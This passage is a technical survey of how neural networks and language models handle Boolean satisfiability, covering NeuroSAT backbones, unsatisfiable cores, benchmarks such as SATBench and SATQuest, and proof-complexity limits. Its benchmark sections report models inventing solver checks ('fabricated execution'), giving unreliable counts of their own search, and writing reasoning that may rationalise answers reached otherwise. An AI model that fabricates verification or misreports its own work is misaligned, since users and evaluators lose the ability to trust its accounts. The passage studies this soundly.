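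Finding three variables among a thousand is impressive, and it comes close to locating the conflict. The added clause is necessary, so it belongs to every minimal core. If the same thing happened on F, with c1 as the added clause, the network would single out a first, and then b and c, which occur in the clauses that a supports. But Shoham and colleagues checked the pattern by looking at 100 plots rather than computing a score, and their comparison doesn't isolate the backbone.

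These formulas constrain their variables strongly. Each variable occurs in 45 clauses on average. A clause that the chosen assignment satisfies can have seven patterns of true and false literals, and in one of them a given variable is the only one that satisfies it. A variable's support, the number of clauses that only it satisfies, is therefore 45/7 on average, or about 6.4. By chance, only about 0.16% of variables have no support. The variables outside the backbone are mostly these rare free ones, and if the added clause contains them, flipping one is usually enough to satisfy it. If the clause contains only backbone variables, no single flip works, and it stays violated. So NeuroSAT may be reacting to a clause that it can't satisfy, without any record of which variables are forced.

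The second experiment used formulas from SATLIB, a public library that includes random formulas with 100 variables and a backbone of a chosen size. Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT on 800 formulas for each of four backbone sizes: 30, 50, 70 and 90 variables. NeuroSAT found a solution exactly when every backbone variable was outside the zero-support zone.

We would expect the first of these results if NeuroSAT encodes only support. A backbone variable has a support of at least 1 in every solution, so any network that encodes support accurately will keep the variable out of the zone.

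NeuroSAT's imperfect encoding complicates this a little. On the dense random formulas, the range for support 1 starts at 1.6, inside the zone, so we might expect a few backbone variables with support 1 to fall there too, but none did. Perhaps the encoding is more accurate on smaller formulas, or backbone variables usually have more support, or the vectors do contain extra information.

The result for failed runs is a weak test. Even if each backbone variable independently had only a 5% chance of being in the zone, at least one would be there in 79% of runs with 30 backbone variables and 99% of runs with 90.

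Support also can't substitute for the backbone, because a variable outside the backbone can have support in every solution. For example, the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) is true when exactly one of x and y is true. If x is true and y is false, x alone satisfies the first clause and y alone satisfies the second. In the other solution, y alone satisfies the first clause and x alone satisfies the second. Both variables have a support of 1 in every solution, but the backbone is empty.

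A variable outside the backbone can even have large support. If a clause (¬x ∨ y) for every ordered pair of ten variables forces them all to be equal, each variable has a support of 9 in both solutions. None of them is in the backbone, because all ten can change together.

To test whether NeuroSAT's vectors contain more than support, a researcher would have to compare backbone variables with non-backbone variables that have the same support. In G, b and e are such a pair in the solution where only e is true. If the vectors differ systematically across many such pairs, after controlling for how often each variable occurs, they contain information about the backbone that support doesn't explain. The two-clause formula above would have to be part of a larger formula that breaks its symmetry, because NeuroSAT can't distinguish x from ¬x in the two-clause formula alone.

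The comparison should also include local backbones, which could matter more than the ordinary backbone to a search that stays within one cluster of solutions.

Simple counts can explain a lot in other problems too. *Learning to Rank* (Shoham, Haber and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that look for the largest clique in a graph and found that the main principal component ranks nodes largely by their number of neighbours. This count is useful for finding cliques, but it is a much simpler property than belonging to one.

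### Violating as few clauses as possible

*Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) interprets the search differently, comparing NeuroSAT to an approximation method for MaxSAT, the problem of finding an assignment that violates as few clauses as possible.

The method replaces each variable x with a vector vₓ of length 1, and uses another such vector, t, to represent "true". If vₓ points in the same direction as t, x is true, and if it points in the opposite direction, x is false. The clause (x ∨ y) then gets the score

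(3 + t·vₓ + t·v_y − vₓ·v_y) / 4

where the dots are inner products. For a negated literal, the vector changes sign. When every vector is either t or −t, the score is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it is violated. But the vectors may also point in any other direction, so an algorithm can improve the total score gradually instead of switching values one at a time. At the end, it rounds each vector to true or false.

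To test the comparison, Hůla and colleagues ran NeuroSAT on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause. They set t to the average vector of the literals that end up true, and computed the total score after each round. This score increased over the rounds, although nobody had trained the network to maximise it.

They also removed the final voting step and classified formulas only by how cleanly the literal vectors separated into two clusters. Accuracy was again 85%. Checking whether an assignment has formed is therefore enough to reproduce NeuroSAT's accuracy, without a separate sign of a contradiction.

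When the network started from random vectors instead of identical ones, it often found different solutions to the same formula. With 32 attempts per formula, it solved 89% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, compared with 80% for a single attempt. Backbone literals are the same in every solution, so a researcher who compares the solutions will find them among the literals that never change, even if the network does not represent them as forced.

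Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, counted how many clauses the current assignment violates in each round. The number drops quickly at first and then slowly, as it would in most methods that improve an assignment gradually. One of their networks ended with a single violated clause on 95.6% of UNSAT SR formulas with 40 variables. That is the best possible result, since an SR formula is satisfiable without its last clause.

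If a network behaves this way on an UNSAT formula, it finds clauses whose removal would make the formula satisfiable, rather than a core. When its assignment is optimal for MaxSAT, the violated clauses form a smallest correction set, which for F is {c1}. If an assignment violates just one clause of an UNSAT formula, that clause belongs to every core. So in those 95.6% of cases, the network's assignment identifies one clause that every core contains. It doesn't identify the other core clauses, and there is no sign that the network uses this one to decide on its answer.

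However, Mojžíšek and colleagues trained that network to output assignments. For networks trained only on the answer, they recovered assignments by clustering the vectors. On UNSAT formulas, these assignments violated 2.6 to 5.3 clauses on average, depending on the architecture. Such networks seem to develop assignments, but they are not especially good at MaxSAT.

The exact algorithm is still unknown. Hůla and colleagues say that more research is needed to determine how the messages improve the vectors, and Mojžíšek and colleagues hope to derive the network's update rules from an explicit objective. A rising score or a falling number of violated clauses is also compatible with the WalkSAT interpretation. Which interpretation is right matters little for explaining UNSAT answers, because neither method searches for a core.

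### Could message passing prove a formula UNSAT?

Perhaps NeuroSAT doesn't search for contradictions because its architecture makes that difficult. Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, argue along these lines. Solvers that can prove formulas UNSAT change the formula as they work by deleting satisfied clauses, shortening others and, in CDCL, adding new ones. A message-passing network works on a fixed graph and applies the same update in every round, so each literal always receives messages from the same clauses. Chen and Yang conclude that such a network can't simulate these solvers. They also describe message and update functions that would let it simulate WalkSAT.

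The first half of the argument proves less than it seems to. A network doesn't need to delete a clause from the graph if it can mark the clause as satisfied in that clause's vector. Unit propagation, for example, can run on a fixed graph:

1. Each clause counts its literals and how many of them are known to be false.
2. If all but one are false, the clause sends a signal to its literals. The one that isn't false becomes true, and its negation becomes false.
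3. If all of a clause's literals are false, there is a conflict.

On F, this finds the conflict in M1, and a few numbers per node are enough to store the counts and truth values. New clauses are harder to store because a fixed graph has no nodes for them, and a CDCL solver may learn far more clauses than the vectors of the original nodes could hold.

The WalkSAT construction also needs a way to compare all the literals in the formula, which ordinary message passing doesn't provide. In each round, it flips the one literal with the largest message in the entire formula, but a literal receives messages only from the clauses that contain it and from its negation. Without the comparison, several literals could flip at once.

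Chen and Yang say they do not claim that networks are provably unable to establish unsatisfiability. They acknowledge that networks do better when a formula has a small core, as NeuroUNSAT did. Their argument makes it plausible that training on SR formulas leads to local search rather than proof, but it doesn't rule out a network that reasons about conflicts, at least when the proof is short.

### A transformer that tries every assignment

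The most detailed account of a network that answers "SAT" or "UNSAT" is of one trained on a much smaller problem. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses, two literals per clause and at most five variables. The transformer reads the formula as text and predicts one more symbol, "s" or "u". It classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

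An algorithm can efficiently solve formulas with two literals per clause by following implications. For example, (¬a ∨ b) and (¬b ∨ c) together mean that a implies c. Such a formula is UNSAT exactly when some variable implies its negation and its negation implies the variable. A network that followed implications this way would be reasoning about conflicts, and its internal steps might correspond to the clauses of a core.

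The transformer instead can effectively try every assignment, since five variables allow only 32. In its first layer, the vector for the second literal of each clause takes in information from the first literal, so that it represents the whole clause. The second layer collects these clause vectors and passes them to 512 neurons, of which only 34 affect the answer. Each of the 34 responds to formulas satisfied by particular assignments, and strong activity in any one is enough to produce the answer "SAT".

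All 34 neurons push the answer towards "SAT", and none of them detects a contradiction. Like NeuroSAT, the transformer answers "UNSAT" by default when no assignment works. Its behaviour may still agree well with minimal cores, but no step in its computation corresponds to one.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this account in two ways. First, they checked whether it predicts the transformer's internal state. They then replaced part of the transformer's computation with their description of it, converted the result back into the numbers that the next part expects, and checked whether the final answer changed. They tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple one lists the assignments to which each neuron responds. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron, which can also express that some assignments reduce its activity. The table gives upper limits for the error rates, with 95%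 confidence:

| Part of the transformer | Internal state predicted wrongly | Answer changed after replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer, as a list of clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| 34 neurons, simple description | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Final step, "SAT if any neuron is active" | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A prediction counts as wrong if it is wrong for any of the 34 neurons, so the 18.2% error rate would correspond to only about 0.6% per neuron if the errors were independent. The simple description is worse at predicting what the neurons do, yet replacing the neurons with it changes fewer answers. A description can therefore preserve the answers well without being the best account of the computation, which is why Palumbo and colleagues require both tests.

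Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but they had to set active neurons to 2 when they put their description back into the transformer. Without this boost, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of answers with the simple description and 24.9% with the decision trees. So the strength of a neuron's activity matters, and a list of active neurons omits it.

Trying every assignment is practical only for tiny formulas. With 20 variables there are over a million assignments, far more than this transformer has neurons, so a network trained on larger formulas would have to learn something else. The same tests could still settle the question about NeuroSAT and backbones. A researcher could pause NeuroSAT during a run, replace each literal's vector with the average vector for its truth value and support, and resume the run. If NeuroSAT still solved as many formulas,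 it wouldn't need any further information about the backbone from that point on. If it solved fewer, the researcher could compute separate averages for variables inside and outside the backbone and see whether that restored performance.

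## Do language models' written arguments name the real conflict?

Unlike the networks in the last section, a language model can write out reasons for its answer, and a reader can check each step against the formula. Researchers have compared such arguments with cores in two main ways. In SATBench, a second language model decides whether an argument matches a stored core, and it accepts most arguments for correct "UNSAT" answers. In another benchmark, SATQuest, models must list the clauses of a minimal core, and their lists often fail a solver's check.

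Three studies from 2026 examine why models miss a conflict. All five studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not hold for current models.

### Puzzles with a language model as judge

SATBench has 2,100 puzzles. Wei and colleagues generated formulas with 4 to 50 clauses and used a language model to turn each one into a story. In a story for F, a could mean "Alice plays jazz" and b "Bob plays jazz", and c2 would become "Either Alice doesn't play jazz, or Bob does." The model being tested can't use any tools and has to answer "SAT" with an assignment, or "UNSAT" with an explanation of why some of the conditions can't all hold.

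GPT-4o graded the reasoning of the five best models, but only where the answer was right. For a "SAT" answer, it extracted the assignment from the text and checked it against the clauses. For an "UNSAT" answer, it compared the argument with the stored core.

| Model | SAT puzzles: right answer | Valid assignment | UNSAT puzzles: right answer | Accepted argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |
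| o4-mini | 95.0% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 63.3% | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0% | 46.1% | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 51.9% | 60.7% | 52.4% |

All five models date from April 2025 or earlier. The percentages appear to be shares of all puzzles of each kind, including those the model got wrong. If so, GPT-4o accepted 84% to 92% of the arguments for correct "UNSAT" answers, but only 56% to 83% of the assignments for correct "SAT" answers.

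This is surprising, because an assignment should be easier to get right than a proof. Wei and colleagues attribute it to a bias towards answering "SAT" without having found a valid assignment. The bias is extreme in some weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini, which correctly classified 89% of the satisfiable puzzles with more than 30 clauses but only 13% of the unsatisfiable ones. A model like this answers "SAT" by default and may answer "UNSAT" mainly when it has found a contradiction. NeuroSAT defaults to "UNSAT" instead, and its "SAT" answers are the ones backed by evidence.

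### What the judge accepts

When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it was right on only 19% of the unsatisfiable puzzles with more than 30 clauses. Checking an argument is easier than finding one, but GPT-4o would probably still be an unreliable judge without the stored core.

GPT-4o's instructions are unclear about what to do with a valid argument that uses a different core. Under them, an argument doesn't have to name the core, as long as its contradiction is logically valid and reflects "the actual cause", but GPT-4o must also reject an argument that doesn't match the stored reason. Suppose the stored reason for F is M1 = {c1, c2, c3} and a model gives a correct argument from M2 = {c1, c4, c5, c6}. GPT-4o could accept or reject this argument and still be following its instructions. How much this matters depends on how many of the puzzles have several minimal cores.

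The stored core can also fail to match the story. Wei and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found that 97% of the translations from clauses to conditions were right. One of the errors turned a clause of the form (¬x ∨ y) into "if not x, then y", which means (x ∨ y). If this happened to c2 in F, the condition in the story would become "Alice or Bob plays jazz". The puzzle would still be UNSAT because of M2, so using a solver only to check whether the answer has changed would miss the error. But c1, c3 and the new c2 no longer conflict, so a judge given M1 as the stored core would compare arguments with a conflict that isn't in the story.

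In the same check, GPT-4o's verdicts on the models' reasoning were right 93% of the time. The sample was only 100, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%. Wei and colleagues don't give separate figures for SAT and UNSAT. DeepSeek-R1's overall lead of 2.5 percentage points over o4-mini is smaller than GPT-4o's 7% error rate, so it isn't good evidence that R1 argues better.

GPT-4o's most common error was to extract an assignment incompletely and then reject sound reasoning. This makes the "SAT" figures too low, but probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if all seven errors were on satisfiable puzzles, and these were half of the sample, GPT-4o would be wrong about 14% of them, which is less than the 37-percentage-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures for satisfiable puzzles.

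If a language model listed the clauses that an argument uses, a solver could do part of the judging, but it wouldn't check the steps. Suppose a model writes that c1 makes a true, c2 then makes b false, and c3 requires b to be true. It has named exactly the clauses of M1, so the list would pass the solver's check, but the argument gets two of them wrong. To catch this, a program would also have to check that each step follows from the clauses, as it would for a solver's proof.

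### Asking for a minimal core directly

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, avoid the need for a judge by asking for the clauses themselves. Their test set has 140 pairs of formulas, one SAT and one UNSAT, with 3 to 16 variables and four times as many clauses. There are five tasks:

- decide whether a formula is SAT
- find a satisfying assignment
- find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible
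- find a correction set
- find a minimal core

For the last two, the model answers with a string that has one digit per clause. On F, 1110000 stands for M1 and 1001110 for M2. A solver checks the string, so both answers count as correct. The string 1110001 is incorrect because it includes the irrelevant clause c7.

Across all five tasks and four ways of presenting the formulas, o3-mini averaged 56%, DeepSeek-R1 42%, QwQ-32B 40%, GPT-4.1 38% and DeepSeek-V3 36%. The newest of these models, GPT-4.1, is from April 2025. Almost every model did worst on correction sets and minimal cores.

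Zhao and colleagues also examined the errors of three models on 20 of the pairs, written in mathematical notation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each wrong answer with one or more types of error, and a person checked a tenth of the labels. From the share of answers with at least one type of error, we can work out the most that each model can have got right:

| Model | Satisfying assignment | Correction set | Minimal core |
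| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The most common label for wrong cores was "fabricated execution", meaning the model made up a solver state or a check. For example, it might write that a clause is satisfied when it isn't. On the hardest formulas, o3-mini's answers to the core and correction-set questions got shorter, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model stopped working through the problem and invented a shortcut.

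These results aren't directly comparable to the accepted arguments in SATBench, which look much better, because SATBench only grades arguments for correct answers and can accept an argument that includes unnecessary clauses. SATBench's conflicts may also be smaller. Its formulas have 36 variables and 21 clauses on average, and a minimal core always has more clauses than variables, so a core has to leave out many of the variables. SATQuest's formulas have four clauses per variable, so their cores can involve most of the formula.

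The answer format may also explain some of the failures. With 16 variables, the string has 64 digits, and a model that has found the right clauses can still put a 1 in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that long strings may be a problem for smaller models. It would be useful to let models list the clause numbers instead and see how much the scores improve.

### Does the size of the core matter, or the size of the formula?

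A longer formula usually has both a larger core and more irrelevant clauses. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, built a generator that controls the two separately. Its formulas have two literals per clause. To make one UNSAT, the generator plants a chain of implications from a literal to its negation and another chain back. A small example is

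(¬x ∨ y), (¬y ∨ ¬x), (x ∨ z), (¬z ∨ x)

If x is true, then y is true, which makes x false. If x is false, then z is true, which makes x true. Removing any of the four clauses breaks one of these chains and makes the formula satisfiable, so all four are necessary. The generator can then add filler clauses that use only new variables and are jointly satisfiable. The planted core remains the only minimal core, so the M1-or-M2 problem does not arise.

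Es-sebbani and colleagues wrote out each formula in plain sentences, in six different versions. They tested seven open models, the newest of which, OLMo 3.1, is from December 2025. The table shows how often some of them recognised that a formula was UNSAT, with 60 prompts for each length:

| Model | 5 clauses | 20 clauses | 50 clauses | 100 clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 97% | 82% | 77% |
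| OLMo 3.1 32B | 98% | 88% | 65% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 65% | 40% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 93% | 57% | 40% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 83% | 42% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 18% | 12% | 20% |

Unfinished answers count as wrong, which lowers the scores of the Phi models in particular. Llama 3.3 mostly just answered "SAT".

To separate the effect of the core from that of the filler, Es-sebbani and colleagues compared formulas with 75 core clauses, 75 core clauses plus 25 filler clauses, and 100 core clauses. They made a similar comparison with 20 core clauses and 30 filler clauses. The differences were significant for all three satisfiable types of formula, but not for the unsatisfiable one. The study's design is right for testing whether large cores or filler make models fail, but its results don't settle the question.

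The formula sizes may be one reason. Most models did about equally well with 75 and 100 clauses in the main experiment, so there was hardly any drop to explain. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, went from 45% to 40%, and Qwen3-Next from 73% to 77%. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 93% to 57% between 20 and 50 clauses, so more formulas in this range would be a better test.

How a core's clauses are divided between the two chains may matter too, even when the number of clauses is the same. Es-sebbani and colleagues expected cores with one long chain and one short one to be hardest. At 75 clauses, accuracy was instead lowest when both chains were about equally long, but the effect wasn't consistent at other sizes.

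They graded only the yes-or-no answer on UNSAT formulas, so these results don't show whether a model that answered "UNSAT" had found the planted core. A generator like this would make that easy to check, because each UNSAT formula has only one minimal core.

For satisfiable formulas, a program rather than a language model checked the assignments. In one type of formula, a few free variables determine all the others. On formulas of this type with 50 clauses, Qwen3-Next answered "SAT" 98% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 100%, but each gave a valid assignment only 8% of the time. This supports Wei and colleagues' view that models give many correct "SAT" answers without having found a solution.

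Another type of formula has a planted backbone. For each backbone variable x that must be true, the formula contains (x ∨ y) and (x ∨ ¬y), where y is a new variable. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on average as the share of backbone variables rose from none to all. A valid assignment doesn't show whether the model identified which values were forced.

Results also depend on how the problem is presented. Shuffling the clauses changed the results for every type of formula, though only slightly for unsatisfiable ones. When a language model wrote the clauses as spy, heist or detective stories, accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than with fixed sentence patterns. Training doesn't necessarily help with this. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with a reward for each satisfying assignment that a solver confirmed. Its score on problems in mathematical notation rose from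 13% to 71%, but its score on the same kind of problem told as a story fell from 4% to under 1%.

### Pairs that differ in one clause

A model that always answers "SAT" gets half of a balanced test set right. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) therefore count a model as correct only if it gets both formulas in a matched pair right. They generated 70 random UNSAT formulas of each size, with three literals per clause, and made a SAT version of each by negating a literal, replacing a literal or deleting a clause. Always answering "SAT" scores 0 on this measure, and guessing at random scores 0.25.

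The 12 models tested included GPT-5, from August 2025. With 5 or 10 variables, scores were generally high. With 25 variables, GPT-5 scored 0.79, while models without special training for reasoning mostly scored below 0.2. That is worse than random guessing, because they so often gave the same answer to both formulas. With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 0.35, but this figure is uncertain because only about 20% of its runs finished in time.

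GPT-5's performance also depended on how the problem was written. Zhang and colleagues translated the formulas into the graph problem of deciding whether a given number of nodes can cover every edge. The translation doesn't change the right answer, but GPT-5's score for formulas with 25 variables dropped from 0.79 to about 0.27.

Zhang and colleagues graded only the answers, but their pairs could also be used to check arguments. Changing or deleting one clause makes the formula SAT, so that clause is necessary, as c1 is in F. Any valid argument for "UNSAT" has to use it, and an argument that never mentions it must be incomplete or wrong. This test wouldn't catch every bad argument, but it needs no stored core and treats M1 and M2 equally.

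### Do models miss conflicts because they don't look for them?

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) studies models' written reasoning without assuming that it describes what happens inside the model. It tests five fairly small or old models: Qwen3-8B and 14B, Llama3-8B and 70B, and OLMo2-13B. A program matched patterns in the wording of each sentence to sort it into categories such as proposing values for variables, checking clauses, and looking for a contradiction.

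The Qwen models recognised nearly all of the UNSAT formulas, but the others often answered "SAT" for them. At medium difficulty, Llama3-70B correctly classified 53% of the SAT formulas and only 16% of the UNSAT ones. When the Llama and OLMo models wrongly answered "SAT", their reasoning contained less search for contradictions and more checking of candidate assignments than when they correctly answered "UNSAT".

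Reasoning that ends in "SAT" naturally contains more sentences about assignments, so Sourav and Balwani repeated the comparison without the features that directly reflect the answer. They could still tell the two kinds of reasoning apart fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 for both Llama models and 0.91 for OLMo2. But when they used only the sentences before the final answer, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The difference may therefore lie mostly in the sentences around the answer, so it is weak evidence that the models failed because they searched the wrong way from the start.

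They also asked Llama3-70B to retry 52 cases in which it had wrongly answered "SAT". A general request to think carefully fixed 6 of them. A second prompt, which told the model to split the problem into cases, work out what follows in each and look for contradictions, fixed 44. On the full set of formulas in this experiment, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because every formula in the experiment was UNSAT. The second prompt told the model that its previous answer had been "SAT" and that the formula might be UNSAT. A model that took the hint and answered "UNSAT" without finding any conflict would have been marked correct. In the new reasoning, the share of sentences that searched for contradictions rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, but the prompt had asked for that search, and nobody checked whether the contradictions were real.

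Running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show whether the prompt improves the model's reasoning or only makes it more likely to answer "UNSAT". Matched pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues would be ideal, since a model that always answered "UNSAT" would score 0 on them.

### What a correct argument leaves open

A correct argument from M1 proves that F is UNSAT, but M1 may have predicted the answer first, perhaps because F has several unit clauses, and then generated an argument to support it.

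Sourav and Balwani summarise earlier evidence that models sometimes leave out factors that influenced their answers, or give plausible reasons for conclusions they reached in other ways. How much the answer depends on the written reasoning varies with the task and model size. If developers reward models for reasoning that looks right, the text may become more convincing while revealing less about the computation.

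Zhang and colleagues found that models' reports about their own search can be unreliable. In one experiment, they gave each model random formulas with 75 variables and 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable, then asked how many times it had guessed and backtracked. A solver has to guess most often near the threshold of about 4.26, but most models' counts had no peak there. A model doesn't have to search the way a solver does, so this alone doesn't prove that the counts were made up, but they clearly can't serve as a record of solver-like search.

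On the other hand, when a problem takes many steps, the written argument is probably part of the language model's computation, though not necessarily all of it. The model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, but it can store intermediate results in the text and use them as input for later words.

We can test this by changing the argument. We use the formula with only c1, c2, c3 and c7, which lacks F's second conflict. We let the model write that c1 makes a true, replace its next step with the false claim that c2 allows b to be false, and let it continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, the model should tend to answer "SAT". If it still answers "UNSAT" without pointing out the mistake, the answer must come from something else, such as rereading the clauses or an answer it had computed before it started writing.

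## When are cores and backbones the wrong reference?

A core or backbone can be correct and still be a bad reference. Some networks can't identify a particular core, no matter how well they reason. Some cores contain the whole formula, some backbones are empty, and both can depend on how the problem is written as clauses. Several of these failures have simple fixes, but others need a different kind of reference.

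### Symmetric cores

The formula K has five clauses:

| Clause | Literals |
| --- | --- |
| k1 | (a) |
| k2 | (¬a ∨ b) |
| k3 | (¬b) |
| k4 | (¬a ∨ c) |
| k5 | (¬c) |

The minimal cores of K are {k1, k2, k3} and {k1, k4, k5}. Swapping the names b and c exchanges k2 with k4 and k3 with k5. It therefore exchanges the two cores but leaves K unchanged.

If a network scores clauses without regard to variable names or clause order, each clause keeps its score when we rename the variables. Swapping b and c turns k2 into k4, so k4 gets the score that k2 had. But the swapped formula is still K, so k4 must also keep its own score. Therefore k2 and k4 have equal scores, and so do k3 and k5.

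In a message-passing network, the nodes for k2 and k4 start with the same vector, as do those for b and c. If matching nodes have equal vectors before a round, they receive equal messages and still have equal vectors afterwards.

Any cutoff on the scores therefore includes both k2 and k4 or neither, and likewise for k3 and k5. Of the eight sets of clauses that meet this condition, only K itself is UNSAT. K has an F1 score of 0.75 against either minimal core, and none of the other seven sets scores higher. In the 20-step chain formula, the two routes at each step are interchangeable, so the only core such a network can select is all 82 clauses.

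If the training labels use each core of K half the time, the network learns their average, as it would for F. So a low score on K isn't evidence that the network missed the conflicts.

One remedy is to select clauses one at a time. The program breaks the first tie at random, marks the chosen clause in the graph and runs the network again. Marking k2 distinguishes it from k4, so the network can complete the core that contains k2. A solver should then check the result, because comparing it with one stored core would still penalise half of the correct answers. Language models don't have this limitation, since b and c are different symbols in the text, but their choice may depend on the names or on which clause comes first.

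### Foldable formulas

Symmetry in K prevents a network from selecting a core, but the network can still output "UNSAT". For other formulas, a standard graph network can't even output the right answer, as the three-variable pair from Peltonen and Wattenhofer showed. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia, 2025) describes when this can happen.

The Weisfeiler-Leman test colours the nodes of a graph. Nodes with the same initial label start with the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its old one, its neighbours' colours and the labels on the edges between them. Two formulas get the same colours exactly when every standard network gives them the same output.

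Their example has six variables. One formula arranges them in a ring and requires neighbours to have different values, which is possible if the values alternate. The other arranges them in two separate rings of three, which is impossible, because two of any three variables must be equal. Every variable has two neighbours in both formulas, so the colours are the same. Each ring of three is a minimal core with six clauses, but a standard network's answer can't depend on these cores.

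Cardillo and colleagues call a formula foldable if two of its variables or two of its clauses end up with the same colour. For any finite set of formulas that aren't foldable, some standard network can classify all of them correctly. A foldable formula may or may not be misclassified. K is foldable because b and c share a colour, and F because e and f do, but a network that runs unit propagation on the graph would classify both correctly.

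As a remedy, Cardillo and colleagues discuss giving each node a random number as an extra input, so that no two nodes look the same. They show that for any finite set of formulas, some network of this kind has an error probability as close to zero as we like, but training may not find such a network. The random numbers also let a network single out one of the cores of K, but which core it singles out can change from run to run.

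### Cores that cover most of the formula

In a large random 3-SAT formula, every core is large. By Hall's theorem, if every group of clauses in a set contains at least as many variables as clauses, we can assign each clause its own variable. Setting each variable to satisfy its clause then satisfies the whole set, so a core must contain some group with more clauses than variables. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) uses Hall's condition to show that small sets of clauses are satisfiable when each clause has about log n literals.

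For 3-SAT, we can estimate how large such a group has to be. Take n variables and 4.26n random clauses, close to the threshold. The expected number of groups of s clauses that fit within some set of s variables is at most

C(4.26n, s) × C(n, s) × (s/n)³ˢ ≤ (31.5 s/n)ˢ

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of m. The first factor counts the groups of clauses and the second counts the sets of variables. The third is an upper limit on the probability that all s clauses fall within the chosen set. If n is large, the total over all s up to n/40 is close to zero. Every core of a formula with a million variables therefore almost certainly has more than 25,000 clauses.

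For 200 variables, this limit is only five clauses, so it explains little about the formulas used in most experiments. In practice, formulas of that size have far larger cores, and the ones Tönshoff and Grohe extracted usually contained every variable.

Resolution refutations of such formulas are also almost always exponentially long, as Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in *Many hard examples for resolution* (1988) for any fixed number of clauses per variable above the threshold. Identifying the right clauses in a large random formula is therefore only a small part of explaining why the formula is unsatisfiable.

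If a core is nearly the whole formula, no scoring rule can make it informative. It is better to test models on formulas with small planted cores, after a solver has confirmed that there are no other cores. Scoring variables by their importance in the proof, as Selsam and Bjørner suggest, would also help, because a proof can use some variables much more than others even when the core contains all of them.

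### Cores that don't show why the clauses conflict

The pigeonhole formula for n+1 pigeons and n holes has one clause per pigeon, requiring that pigeon to be in some hole. It also has one clause for every hole and every pair of pigeons, preventing the two from sharing that hole.

This formula is its own only minimal core, because removing any clause makes it satisfiable:

- Without the clause for one pigeon, that pigeon can stay out and the other n pigeons take one hole each.
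- Without the clause that keeps two particular pigeons from sharing a particular hole, those two can share it and the other n−1 pigeons take the remaining holes.

The pigeonhole formula with ten holes has 561 clauses, and its only unsatisfiable core contains all of them. A model that lists every clause therefore matches the reference perfectly, but so does a program that lists every clause of any formula. Haken proved in *The intractability of resolution* (1985) that these formulas have no short resolution proofs, so a resolution-based solver can't supply a short argument to accompany the list.

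A person would explain why a pigeonhole formula is unsatisfiable by saying that there are more pigeons than holes. This argument is short and convincing, but no subset of the clauses expresses it, because it depends on counting all the pigeons at once. Nobody knows of a similarly short argument for random 3-SAT formulas.

The remedy is a proof system that can express the argument, such as extended resolution, which allows new variables. Cook's short proofs remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. A new variable is true when pigeon i is in hole j after a rearrangement, in which any pigeon in the last hole moves to the last pigeon's hole. The last pigeon and last hole can then be dropped, which reduces n+1 pigeons and n holes to n pigeons and n−1 holes. Repeating this leaves two pigeons and one hole.

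Another option is to write the rules as inequalities. If each pigeon occupies at least one hole, the ten holes contain at least eleven pigeons. If each hole contains at most one pigeon, they contain at most ten. This uses 21 constraints instead of 561 clauses, and adding them up gives the contradiction. The scheduling explanation from WhyUnsat was also easy to follow because the reader could add up hours.

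### Empty and total backbones

A graph colouring formula has a variable for each pair of node and colour, and it requires neighbouring nodes to have different colours. Swapping two colours everywhere, such as red and blue, turns any solution into another. A node that is red in one solution is therefore blue in another, so with two or more colours, no literal about a node's colour is true in every solution and the backbone is empty.

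The backbone can be empty even when the graph leaves almost no choice. For example, suppose there are three colours and four nodes, with the first three nodes all joined to each other and the fourth joined to the first two. The fourth node must have the same colour as the third, so the colours of the first three nodes determine the whole colouring, but the backbone is empty.

One remedy is to fix the colours of the first three nodes, since any solution can be made to match by renaming its colours. The backbone, which was empty, then contains all twelve variables. Another remedy is to record relations that hold in every solution, such as "the fourth node is red exactly when the third is". A solver can test each relation by looking for a solution that violates it, though there are many more pairs of variables to test than single variables.

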